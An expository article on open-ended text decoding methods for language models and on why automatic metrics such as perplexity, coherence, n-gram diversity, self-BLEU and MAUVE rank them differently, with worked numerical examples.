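# Diversity and Quality in Open-Ended Text Decoding, and Why Metrics Rank Decoding Methods Differently

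## What does a decoding method do, and what do quality and diversity mean?

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A decoding method, such as beam search or top-p sampling, is the rule that turns those probabilities into text. A configuration is a decoding method with its settings fixed, such as top-p sampling with p = 0.9. The same model can repeat itself under one configuration and wander off topic under another, so researchers compare configurations as well as models.

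Comparing decoding methods is hardest in open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, where many different outputs are acceptable. Methods that stay close to the most probable text tend to repeat themselves, while methods that more often choose less probable words tend to become incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed both failures by giving OpenAI's GPT-2 Large a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for highly probable text, began a sentence about a study and then repeated the name of the same Mexican university many times. Sampling from the model's full probability distribution produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor's remarks about lunch. Researchers have since proposed many methods that try to avoid both failures, but the automatic metrics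 and human ratings used to judge these methods often rank them differently.

### How a model writes one token at a time

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The decoding method picks a token, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the method picks a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

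In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) splits the choice of a token into two steps. The method first alters the probabilities, then draws one token at random from the result. He compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into segments as long as the tokens' probabilities. Drawing from the unaltered probabilities is called ancestral sampling, or pure sampling. Most of the sampling methods below differ only in how they alter the probabilities before the draw.

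Suppose a model has to continue "The old house stood at the edge of the" and, for simplicity, only five tokens are possible: "forest" with probability 0.50, "town" with 0.20, "village" with 0.15, "cliff" with 0.10 and "moon" with 0.05.

### Searching for probable text

Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, here "forest", instead of drawing one at random. It takes little compute and gives the same output every time. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), notes that it remains in wide use. However, choosing the most probable token at each step can produce a less probable sequence overall. If the most probable token after "forest" has probability 0.30, the greedy two-token continuation has probability 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. If a token can follow "town" with probability 0.90, that pair has probability 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, but greedy search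 misses it because it has already chosen "forest".

Beam search would find it, because it carries several unfinished texts at once. With a beam width of two, it keeps "forest" and "town" after the first step, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the two most probable pairs. At the end it returns the most probable text it has kept. A beam width of one gives greedy search. Each further token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so long texts score worse than short ones. Many implementations correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by a power of the length. Even a wide beam can miss the most probable text, since that text may have been dropped at an early step.

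### Sampling with temperature and truncation

Temperature changes how unequal the probabilities are. The method divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 are squared to give 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025. Dividing these by their sum, 0.325, gives about 0.77, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. A temperature above one makes the probabilities more equal. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy search.

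However, no temperature above zero removes a token entirely. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens in a vocabulary together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step. The chance of avoiding all of them over 500 tokens is then 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million, and even one bad token becomes part of the context for everything after it. To avoid this, truncation removes low-probability tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

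Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, with k fixed in advance. With k = 2, "forest" and "town" remain, and dividing their probabilities by the sum of 0.70 gives 0.71 and 0.29. A fixed k suits some contexts badly. After "The capital of France is", a k of 50 lets in dozens of wrong answers, while at the start of a story the same k may cut off hundreds of reasonable openings.

Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, "forest" and "town" total only 0.70, so the set also includes "village", which raises the total to 0.85. The size of the set depends on the shape of the distribution, and Holtzman and colleagues say it is usually between one and a thousand tokens.

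Min-p sampling sets a threshold by multiplying the highest token probability by a base value. It drops every token below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities, and samples from them. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) recommends base values between 0.05 and 0.1, but 0.15 shows the effect better in this small example. The threshold is then 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075, and only "moon" falls below it.

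| | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k = 2 | Top-p = 0.8 | Min-p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| town | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| village | 0.15 | 0.07 | – | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| cliff | 0.10 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.11 |
| moon | 0.05 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.92 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 1.72 |

The last row gives the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. For each token one multiplies the probability by the logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. With logarithms to base two the unit is the bit, and for the original five tokens the sum is

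0.50 × 1 + 0.20 × 2.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.92 bits.

That is about as uncertain as a choice among 3.8 equally likely tokens. At temperature 0.5 the same sum gives 1.14 bits, or about 2.2 equally likely tokens. Entropy always rises with temperature, toward a limit of 2.32 bits for five equally likely tokens.

These numbers describe a single step, but the effect carries over to whole texts. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) measured the share of two-token sequences that were distinct in the output of OLMo, an openly released model, and in its training text. The share was 0.32 for greedy search, 0.53 for top-p sampling, 0.57 for ancestral sampling and 0.71 for the training text. Truncation somewhat reduced variety, but even without it the model's output was less varied than its training text.

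Typical sampling uses entropy directly, keeping the tokens whose surprise, the negative logarithm of their probability, is close to the entropy of the distribution. In the example, the entropy is 1.92 bits, so "town" (2.32 bits) is closest, and "village" (2.74 bits) is closer than "forest" (1 bit). If the range it keeps is narrow enough, typical sampling therefore excludes the most probable token, "forest", which top-k, top-p and min-p always keep.

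The practical difference between top-p and min-p is clearest when a high temperature has flattened the distribution. Nguyen and colleagues use a sentence that says a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of a missing word. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent, which temperature 3 cuts to 34.4 per cent. Top-p sampling then raises it only to 38.2 per cent, because it has to admit many unlikely tokens before their sum reaches p. Min-p keeps two tokens and gives "light" 80.9 per cent. A temperature of 3 is extreme, and Nguyen and colleagues found the two methods about equal on their benchmarks at temperatures between 0 and 0.5. The order in which a program applies temperature and truncation also changes the outcome. After temperature 0.5, a p of 0.8 keeps two of the five tokens in the example instead of three.

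### Contrastive search

Greedy search repeats itself and sampling can wander, and Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, tried to avoid both without any randomness. Their method, contrastive search, takes the k most probable tokens as candidates, typically between 3 and 10, and gives each a score:

(1 − α) × probability − α × highest similarity to any earlier token.

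The similarity is the cosine between the vectors that the model computes internally for the two tokens, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty for repetition. Suppose the story has already mentioned a forest, k = 3, and the candidates "forest", "town" and "village" have similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 to the earlier text. With α = 0.6 their scores are −0.34, −0.16 and −0.24, so the method chooses "town", which has the highest score. The method is the same as greedy search when α = 0, because the penalty vanishes, and when k = 1, because only the most probable token is a candidate.

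The penalty works only if different tokens have different vectors. In the small GPT-2 that Su and colleagues used, the vectors of tokens within a sentence had similarities above 0.95, so the penalty was nearly the same for every candidate and the choice depended almost entirely on the model's probabilities. After ordinary training on Wikipedia articles, 44 per cent of the two-token sequences in this model's contrastive-search output were repeats. The figure fell below 4 per cent, the level of human text, when Su and colleagues added a training objective that pushes the vectors apart. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, examined 38 models across 16 languages and found such similar vectors only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2, so other models could use the method without retraining.

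Users of some commercial models can no longer choose among these methods. OpenAI instructs developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the temperature and top-p settings unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Luna, the smaller model, allows and GPT-6 Astra does not. Anthropic states in its release notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The provider now sets the rule that picks each token in these systems, so outside researchers who want to vary it must mostly use models with downloadable weights.

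### Open-ended and directed tasks

How well a decoding method works depends heavily on the task. In directed tasks, such as translation and summarisation, the input largely determines what a good output contains. For example, someone translating the German sentence "Der Hund schläft" into English can choose between "The dog is sleeping" and "The dog sleeps", but has few other options. In open-ended tasks, such as storytelling, the prompt rules out some continuations but leaves many others. A story that opens "While the dog slept," could continue with a burglar, a thunderstorm or the dog's dream.

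Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, tested the same methods on both sorts of task. On summaries of news articles, where five people rated each text on an eight-point scale, beam search with a width of five averaged 5.2, top-p sampling 4.0 and ancestral sampling 1.8. On stories the order reversed, and for nearly every prompt the best output from greedy or beam search ranked below the worst from the sampling methods. The models were small by present standards (the stories came from GPT-2), but the result suggests that a ranking of decoding methods on one task may not hold on another. Wang and colleagues offer the partial explanation that beam search suits tasks where the desired length is fairly predictable, which is much more true of translations than of stories.

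The boundary between open-ended and directed tasks is not sharp. Wiher and colleagues first describe dialogue as open-ended and then group it with the directed tasks. In their measurements, dialogue falls between the two. Beam search is rated highly, as in summarisation, but quality and diversity rise together, as in story generation.

### Diversity within a text and across samples

Diversity has two meanings that are easy to confuse because they are measured with similar arithmetic. Within-text diversity is how little a single text repeats itself. When Su and Collier prompted GPT-2 Large with "Kobe Bryant is", beam search produced the same sentence five times, so the output had very low within-text diversity. The usual measure is the share of a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that are distinct.

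Across-sample diversity is how much several outputs for the same prompt differ from one another. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a prompt about the Rolling Stones and their long resentment of Allen Klein, their former manager. The continuations from ancestral sampling all stayed close to the quarrel, covering a memoir after Klein's death, the bad blood, and the band's difficult relationship with its own catalogue. The paper's alternative method, PoolDPP, produced one continuation each about concerts at Madison Square Garden, film of the Monterey festival, a live album, and the band's first record contract. A group of continuations can be narrow even if none of them repeats a phrase.

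A method can therefore do well on one kind of diversity and have none of the other. In Su and Collier's test on web text, contrastive search and top-p sampling scored nearly the same on within-text diversity, at 92.5 and 93.6 per cent. But contrastive search gives one fixed output per prompt, so ten requests with the same prompt produce the same story ten times, while top-p sampling produces ten different ones. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which each of a model's outputs is repetitive but they repeat different things, so the collection looks varied. Its remedy is to report one measure for the single text and another for the whole collection.

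Measuring across-sample diversity takes many outputs per prompt, which is one reason evaluations often leave it out. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions and compared the responses in pairs for similarity in meaning. Wiher and colleagues took up to ten outputs per prompt and focused on this kind of diversity because users of text generators often want a varied set to choose from.

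### Three meanings of quality

Quality is harder to define. Its plainest meaning is a reader's rating, but studies ask readers different questions. Wiher and colleagues asked about fluency and naturalness for stories, and about accuracy and overall quality for summaries. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use automatic metrics instead, which fall into two families based on different definitions of good text.

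One family of metrics measures predictability. The coherence score, for example, is the average log probability of a continuation, given its prompt, under a separate scoring model. The other family measures similarity to human text. MAUVE, the best-known example, scores how closely a collection of generated texts matches a collection of human ones. Su and Collier computed both scores for the same outputs. Of six methods, beam search had the best coherence score, −0.46 against −2.88 for top-p sampling (closer to zero is more predictable), but the worst MAUVE score, 5 out of 100 against 88 for top-p sampling. The Kobe Bryant example shows why the two scores can disagree. Once a sentence has appeared three times, a fourth copy is very easy to predict, but almost no human writer would add it.

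Much of the disagreement between metrics starts with what quality and diversity are taken to mean. Even a single number can be read in two ways. Generation perplexity is low when the model that wrote a text finds it predictable, and a decoding method can be judged by how low its perplexity is or by how close it is to that of human text. Holtzman and colleagues argued for the second, and human text has a perplexity well above the minimum. Similarity to human text also differs from reader preference, since people write plenty of dull prose and a reader may prefer a generated paragraph to a human one. Garcés Arias (2026), in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, therefore measures how closely the coherence and diversity of a generated text match those of human writing, and separately checks whether closeness predicts ratings. Closer texts do tend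 to get higher ratings, but how strongly depends on which human texts serve as the reference and how much of the continuation the score covers.

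## What does each automatic metric reward?

Comparisons of decoding methods rely mainly on five automatic metrics: generation perplexity, the coherence score, n-gram diversity, self-BLEU and MAUVE. Each is a fixed calculation on text, so we can work out what kind of text would score best. Text that repeats itself in a loop scores best on perplexity and coherence, while nonsense can score best on n-gram diversity.

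### Generation perplexity

Generation perplexity starts from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own text. A program averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and raises e to the result:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N).

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities, and the logarithms are natural. Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely choices, so if every token has a probability of 1/15, the perplexity is 15. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give any text a perplexity of 50,000.

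Test-set perplexity is the perplexity of human text under a model, and researchers use it to measure how well the model has learned. It is a poor guide to decoding. Pillutla et al. (2021), in the paper that introduced the MAUVE score, point out that the calculation doesn't use generated text and doesn't work for beam search, which defines no probability for each next token. Truncation can also make test-set perplexity infinite. In the earlier example, top-k sampling with k = 2 allows only "forest" or "town" after "The old house stood at the edge of the", so a human text that continues with "cliff" has zero probability.

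The other quantity is the perplexity of generated text under a model that did not write it. Pillutla and colleagues call this generation perplexity, and it is almost the same as the coherence score.

### The coherence score

Su and Collier introduced the coherence score, which takes its probabilities from a separate scoring model:

coherence = (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N) / N,

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the scoring model's probabilities for the tokens of the continuation, each conditional on the prompt and on all earlier tokens. The scoring model is OPT, which Meta released as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Su and Collier used three sizes of it, to guard against the peculiarities of any one, and later studies usually take the version with 2.7 billion parameters.

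Large language models do well on tests such as choosing the right ending for a passage when the ending with the highest log probability is taken as their answer. Su and Collier reasoned that log probability should also indicate whether a continuation fits its prompt, and named the score accordingly. However, the candidate endings in such tests are mostly normal sentences, and the wrong ones are wrong because they do not fit. Decoding methods can also produce loops, such as the one about Kobe Bryant, and these get the best scores of all.

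A change of subject lowers the coherence score only slightly. The tokens that open the new subject may be improbable, but once they are in the context, the following tokens become predictable again. If the switch lowers the total log probability by 10 units, the coherence score of a 200-token continuation falls by only 0.05. Garcés Arias therefore treats the score as a measure of predictability, separate from logical consistency and the continuity of people and things in a text.

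When the same model scores both, coherence is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity is exp(−coherence). The last column of the table below uses this formula to convert Su and Collier's coherence scores for GPT-2 Large's continuations of web text to perplexity.

| Method | Coherence, OPT 125M | Coherence, OPT 2.7B | Coherence, OPT 13B | Perplexity under OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
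| Beam search | −0.59 | −0.46 | −0.46 | 1.6 |
| Greedy search | −0.72 | −0.58 | −0.60 | 1.8 |
| Contrastive search | −1.93 | −1.52 | −1.56 | 4.6 |
| Typical sampling | −2.45 | −2.20 | −2.25 | 9.0 |
| Top-k sampling | −2.59 | −2.35 | −2.42 | 10.5 |
| Top-p sampling | −3.09 | −2.88 | −2.94 | 17.8 |

The six methods rank in the same order under all three scoring models, although the gaps between them change. Moving from the smallest model to the middle one raises contrastive search's score by 0.41 and top-p sampling's by 0.21. The three models belong to one family, so the table cannot show whether a scorer with different training data would give the same order. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2024) lists this dependence on the scoring model among the limitations of its comparison.

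Perplexity and coherence can rank methods differently when averaged over many texts, even if both use the same scoring model. Suppose method A produces one text with a mean log probability of −0.5 and one with −7, while both of method B's texts have −4.5. Average coherence is −3.75 for A and −4.5 for B, so A looks better. A's perplexities are about 1.6 and 1,097, for an average of 549, while both of B's are about 90, so B looks better. One very improbable text can dominate an average perplexity but has much less effect on an average log probability. This arithmetic alone may explain some of the disagreement between the two metrics in published tables.

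Apart from such differences, a study that reports both coherence and perplexity counts predictability twice. Garces Arias and colleagues compare methods on coherence, perplexity and diversity, treating higher coherence and lower perplexity as better. If a researcher counted how many of these metrics favour each method, the more predictable text would usually start with two of the three. Double counting does less harm under a rule that requires one method to be at least as good as another on every metric, because adding an exact copy of a metric doesn't change the result. A near copy can still turn a clear result into a disagreement when the two scoring models differ slightly.

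### N-gram diversity

The usual measure of within-text diversity multiplies three shares:

diversity = (distinct 2-grams / all 2-grams) × (distinct 3-grams / all 3-grams) × (distinct 4-grams / all 4-grams).

If each word counts as one token, a text that repeats "the cat sat" four times has 12 tokens. It has 11 pairs of adjacent words, of which three are distinct ("the cat", "cat sat" and "sat the"). Three of its 10 three-word runs and three of its 9 four-word runs are also distinct. Its diversity is 3/11 × 3/10 × 3/9 = 0.027. A text that never repeats a pair of adjacent words scores 1, the maximum.

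The score depends on length. If the loop went on for 200 words, it would still have only three distinct n-grams of each size, and its diversity would be about 0.0000035. Ordinary prose also scores lower as it gets longer, because pairs such as "of the" are bound to recur. Garcés Arias notes that the score can recover, since new material after a repetition raises the shares of distinct n-grams. Comparisons therefore need texts of similar length. Very short outputs score high by default, because a text with no n-grams of some size gets a 1 for that size.

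Other studies use the same name for a different formula. Wiher and colleagues average the shares instead of multiplying them, and they include single words and five-word runs. "The cat sat" written four times in a row gets 0.31 under their formula and 0.027 under the product, so a diversity figure from one paper may mean something different in another. Wiher and colleagues also use a cruder test, taken from Holtzman and colleagues, which flags a text as repetitive if it ends with at least three consecutive occurrences of a phrase of two or more words. It does not flag a loop that the model eventually leaves.

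All these formulas count word sequences without measuring meaning, so they give a perfect score both to text that makes the same point in five different wordings and to a list of random words.

### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU measures diversity across samples. It builds on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference translation. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the texts in a set, with each text scored against all the others as references. A high value means the texts resemble one another, so a low value means more diversity.

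Suppose a model has written two outputs, "the cat sat by the window" and "the cat sat by the door". The second text contains five of the first text's six words, four of its five adjacent word pairs, three of its four three-word sequences, and two of its three four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the fourth root of 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 0.76. The second text gets the same score against the first, so the self-BLEU of the pair is 0.76. Ten identical stories would have a self-BLEU of 1, the maximum.

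Like n-gram diversity, Self-BLEU does not measure whether text makes sense. Ten lists of random words share almost no wording, so they get an excellent score.

### Three texts compared

Three twelve-word texts illustrate the differences. The loop is "the cat sat" written four times. The prose is "The cat sat by the window and watched the rain until dark." The word salad is the prose scrambled into "Until the sat window by rain the dark and cat the watched." Assume mean log probabilities of −0.5, −2.7 and −7, respectively. The first two are close to Su and Collier's measurements for beam search and top-p sampling, and the third is a guess at how a model would score a scrambled sentence. Assume also that human sentences of this kind average −2.5, a perplexity of about 12, and repeat no pair of words.

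| | Loop | Prose | Word salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log probability (coherence) | −0.5 | −2.7 | −7 |
| Perplexity | 1.6 | 15 | 1,097 |
| N-gram diversity | 0.027 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from human mean log probability | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Distance from human diversity | 0.973 | 0 | 0 |

If lower perplexity is better, the loop ranks first by a wide margin, and coherence gives the same order because it contains the same information. Diversity ranks the loop last but doesn't distinguish the prose from the word salad, since neither repeats a pair of words. Only the distances from the values for human text rank the prose first.

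If higher is always better on both metrics, using coherence and diversity together can rule out word salad but not a repetitive loop. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Ordinary prose dominates word salad because it is equally diverse and more predictable, which gives it a higher coherence score. It does not dominate the loop, however diverse it is, because the loop has the higher coherence score.

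### Scores to maximise and scores with a target

The example works because the last two rows of the table treat human text as a target. People rate the most probable text badly, so a score that rewards predictability should not simply be maximised, even if some predictability is good. A score with a target has a best value somewhere in the middle, and a text can score too high or too low. Garces Arias and colleagues treat perplexity as a score to minimise, while Pillutla and colleagues, like Holtzman and colleagues before them, compare it with the perplexity of human text.

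The first difficulty with using a target is choosing the scale on which to measure distance from it. Suppose a fourth text has a perplexity of 30. On the perplexity scale, it is about 18 away from the human value of 12, while the loop is only 10.5 away, so the loop looks closer to human writing. In natural logarithms, the fourth text is 0.9 away and the loop 2.0, which reverses the order. This happens because perplexity cannot fall below 1, so an overly predictable text can miss a human value of 12 by at most 11, whereas an overly surprising one can miss it by any amount.

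This asymmetry probably explains part of a result that Pillutla and colleagues use to criticize generation perplexity. In their test on web text with GPT-2, greedy search came closer to the human perplexity than ancestral sampling did, with a gap of 11.3 against 19.3, although greedy search produced repetitive text. The gap for top-p sampling was 1.5. Self-BLEU did no better as a target, since greedy search and top-p sampling were both 0.03 away from the human value. The texts continued different prompts, so a loop in one shared little wording with a loop in another.

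Incoherent text can also come close to the human value, by accident or design. For example, "Rain until dark by the cat sat the cat sat the cat" is four words of salad followed by eight words of loop. If the words keep the averages assumed above, the mean log probability is (4 × −7 + 8 × −0.5) / 12 = −2.67, which is slightly closer to the human value than the prose is. Pillutla and colleagues used this principle to build a decoding method that drew the first 15 per cent of the tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, then chose the rest to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. It produced gibberish that missed the human perplexity by only 0.05, far less than any normal method.

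The short example misses a second target, for diversity, because it scores only 0.35. Garcés Arias tracks both scores through a text and compares their course, as well as their final values, with those of human writing. This would reveal a text that begins as word salad and ends up repeating itself, even if its average scores were perfect.

### MAUVE

MAUVE rewards likeness to human text. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that coherence, fluency and creativity are hard to define mathematically, so they use this likeness as a substitute. No single property, such as predictability, has to represent quality. The score falls when a model often writes text that people would hardly ever write, such as loops (a Type I error), or fails to write some of the things that people do write, for instance because truncation has removed the necessary words (a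 Type II error).

The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect the texts. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated continuations per configuration, and human continuations of the same prompts.
2. Run every text through a language model, GPT-2 Large by default, that turns it into one long vector called an embedding. Similar texts should have similar embeddings.
3. Pool the human and generated embeddings and divide them into clusters of neighbouring points, 500 by default.
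4. Count what share of the human texts, and what share of the generated texts, falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the generated ones.
5. Measure how far apart the two histograms are.

The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P|Q), which is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all clusters. It is zero when the histograms are identical, but infinite if any cluster contains human texts and no generated ones, which happens often. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1. KL(Q|R) measures the Type I error and KL(P|R) measures the Type II error. They convert both to a scale from 0 to 1 by taking exp(−5 × KL), and plot the two numbers against each other for every value of λ. The points form a curve called the divergence frontier, and the area under it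 is the MAUVE score. A score of 1 means the two histograms are identical.

Suppose a model writes only loops, which never occur in the human collection, so that no cluster contains both kinds of text. Then KL(P|R) = −log λ and KL(Q|R) = −log(1 − λ). The points on the curve have coordinates (1 − λ)⁵ and λ⁵, and the area under it is 1/252, or about 0.004, which is the lowest possible score. Pillutla and colleagues chose the factor of 5 in the exponent for legibility. With a factor of 1, the points would lie on a straight line, the lowest possible score would be 0.5, and good and bad methods would be hard to tell apart.

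Suppose that half of the human texts are news reports and half are recipes, each kind in its own cluster, and that a model writes convincing news reports but never a recipe. Its MAUVE score is about 0.28. If instead the human texts are all news reports, and a second model writes convincing reports half the time and gets stuck in repetitive loops the other half, the score is again 0.28, because the formula treats P and Q alike. Someone who wants a reliable writer of news reports would much prefer the first model, but the score does not distinguish the two.

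MAUVE's full divergence curve shows Type I and Type II errors separately. With Grover base, a small news-writing model, Pillutla and colleagues found that top-p sampling made slightly smaller Type I errors than ancestral sampling, meaning it produced less degenerate text, but larger Type II errors, meaning it covered less of the range of human writing.

In Pillutla and colleagues' main test with GPT-2, greedy search had a MAUVE score of 0.02, ancestral sampling 0.88 and top-p sampling 0.94, while a method that produced gibberish with the same perplexity as human text scored 0.06. MAUVE fell steadily as the generated texts became longer, which matches the common observation that long outputs drift. For some models, generation perplexity showed no steady trend with length. Pillutla and colleagues took the ranking from greedy search up to top-p sampling from earlier work and checked whether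 each metric reproduced it, so the test measures agreement with the accepted ranking rather than with readers' judgments.

The metric's results seem to depend mostly on similarity in meaning or style, as the embedding represents it. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with RoBERTa, the rankings barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.993), although using RoBERTa gave greedy search relatively higher scores and small models lower ones. Changing the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 also left the rankings almost intact. In a later paper, Pillutla and colleagues dispute a claim by Pimentel and others that clustering is the key to the metric's success. Two alternatives to clustering worked nearly as well, and even simple word vectors served as embeddings. Versions that compared only strings of characters or words, or used the language model's probabilities directly, did not reproduce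 the expected trends.

These results concern rankings. The scores themselves change with the settings, so MAUVE scores of 0.85 in one paper and 0.90 in another do not show which method is better.

The score also depends on the number of clusters and texts. Too few clusters hide differences between human and generated text and make the score too high, while too few texts per cluster leave random gaps in the histograms and make it too low. The second error shrinks roughly with the square root of the ratio of clusters to texts. With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts of each kind, that ratio is 0.1. With only 500 texts of each kind, it is 1, and each cluster holds an average of one human and one generated text.

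In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) distinguish metrics based on rules from those based on observations. Coherence and diversity apply a rule, set in advance, that predictable and unrepetitive text is good, while MAUVE compares text with a sample of human writing. Using GPT-2 XL, they compared two decoding methods, contrastive search and DoubleExp. Contrastive search scored higher on a combined measure of coherence and diversity (89.7 to 82.2), while DoubleExp scored higher on MAUVE (87.2 to 82.8). Human evaluators preferred contrastive search. One model and two methods are thin evidence for a general preference, but the case shows that a method's outputs can resemble human writing more closely as a collection and still lose when texts are judged individually.

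### Why MAUVE cannot score a single text

Perplexity, coherence and n-gram diversity can each score a single text. MAUVE compares distributions of texts, so it cannot usefully score just one. A single text's histogram has a 1 in one cluster and a 0 in the other 499. If the human texts are spread evenly over the clusters, any single text scores about 0.004, practically the minimum, whether it is a loop, a good story or a page by a human author. If the human texts are spread unevenly, the score depends on how many of them share the text's cluster, which shows how common that sort of text is, not how good it is.

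The single-text scores have the opposite weakness, in that their average over a collection does not show whether the texts differ from one another. If a method returned the same good story for all 5,000 prompts, its average perplexity and n-gram diversity would equal that story's, but its MAUVE score would be close to the minimum and its self-BLEU would be 1.

MAUVE scores a set of texts, while coherence and diversity can be computed for each text, and this limits what researchers can do with each metric. Garces Arias and colleagues compared 354 combinations of model and configuration on each prompt, so they left MAUVE out. Garcés Arias had human ratings for 250 generated texts, five for each of 50 prompts, and could compare every rating with the text's coherence and diversity. He had only one MAUVE value for each of five decoding methods, so he reported it separately as background.

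## Why does the most probable text read badly?

Text that repeats itself in a loop gets the best predictability scores, although no reader wants it. A biased coin helps to explain why. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, because heads is the more probable result of every flip. But a normal run has about 60 heads, so 100 would look suspicious. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses this textbook example to show that the most probable sequence is often not a typical one.

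Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, which makes it about 11 million times less probable. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one of 100 heads, so exactly 60 heads comes up about 8 per cent of the time, and between 50 and 70 heads about 97 per cent of the time.

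Information theorists define the typical set as the sequences whose average surprise per symbol is close to the entropy of the source. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.97 bits per flip. Over 100 flips, a sequence with 60 heads has exactly that average surprise, while a sequence of all heads averages only 0.74 bits. As sequences get longer, the typical set holds nearly all the probability. Greedy search would produce 100 heads every time, whereas ancestral sampling would almost always produce a typical sequence.

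In text the gap is much wider. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents and measured perplexity under the same model. Text from beam search with a width of 16 had a perplexity of 1.48, compared with 12.38 for human text. The geometric mean probability per token was therefore about 0.68 for beam search and about 0.08 for human text.

A more thorough search would not help, because human text is far less probable than what beam search already finds. Beam search favours short texts, which can even make an empty text the most probable choice. With beam widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large stopped immediately after the prompt. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), whom Meister and colleagues cite, found that the most probable translation under a translation model is usually the empty string.

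### The likelihood trap

Holtzman and colleagues also counted how many of their passages ended in a loop. The share was 73.66 per cent for greedy search and 28.94 per cent for beam search, compared with 0.28 per cent for human text and 0.22 per cent for ancestral sampling. Beam search looped less often than greedy search partly because wide beams produce shorter texts, which have less room for a loop.

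These counts compare decoding methods but don't show how quality changes as text becomes more probable. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They chose 100 GPT-2 continuations that covered a wide range of log probabilities and had 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues named this the likelihood trap.

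They illustrate it with responses to two prompts, a report that the Atlanta Falcons have started the 2015 season with four wins and a complaint that a company has changed its phone menu. The last column is calculated assuming 30 tokens per response, the length Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiment.

| Prompt | Log probability | Response | Perplexity at 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcons | −14 | Finishes the sentence, then copies the prompt | 1.6 |
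| Falcons | −74 | Reasonable comment on the team and one of its players | 12 |
| Phone menu | −23 | Finishes the sentence, then copies the prompt | 2.2 |
| Phone menu | −86 | Reasonable complaint about the company | 18 |
| Phone menu | −229 | Nonsense made of names and random letters | 2,100 |

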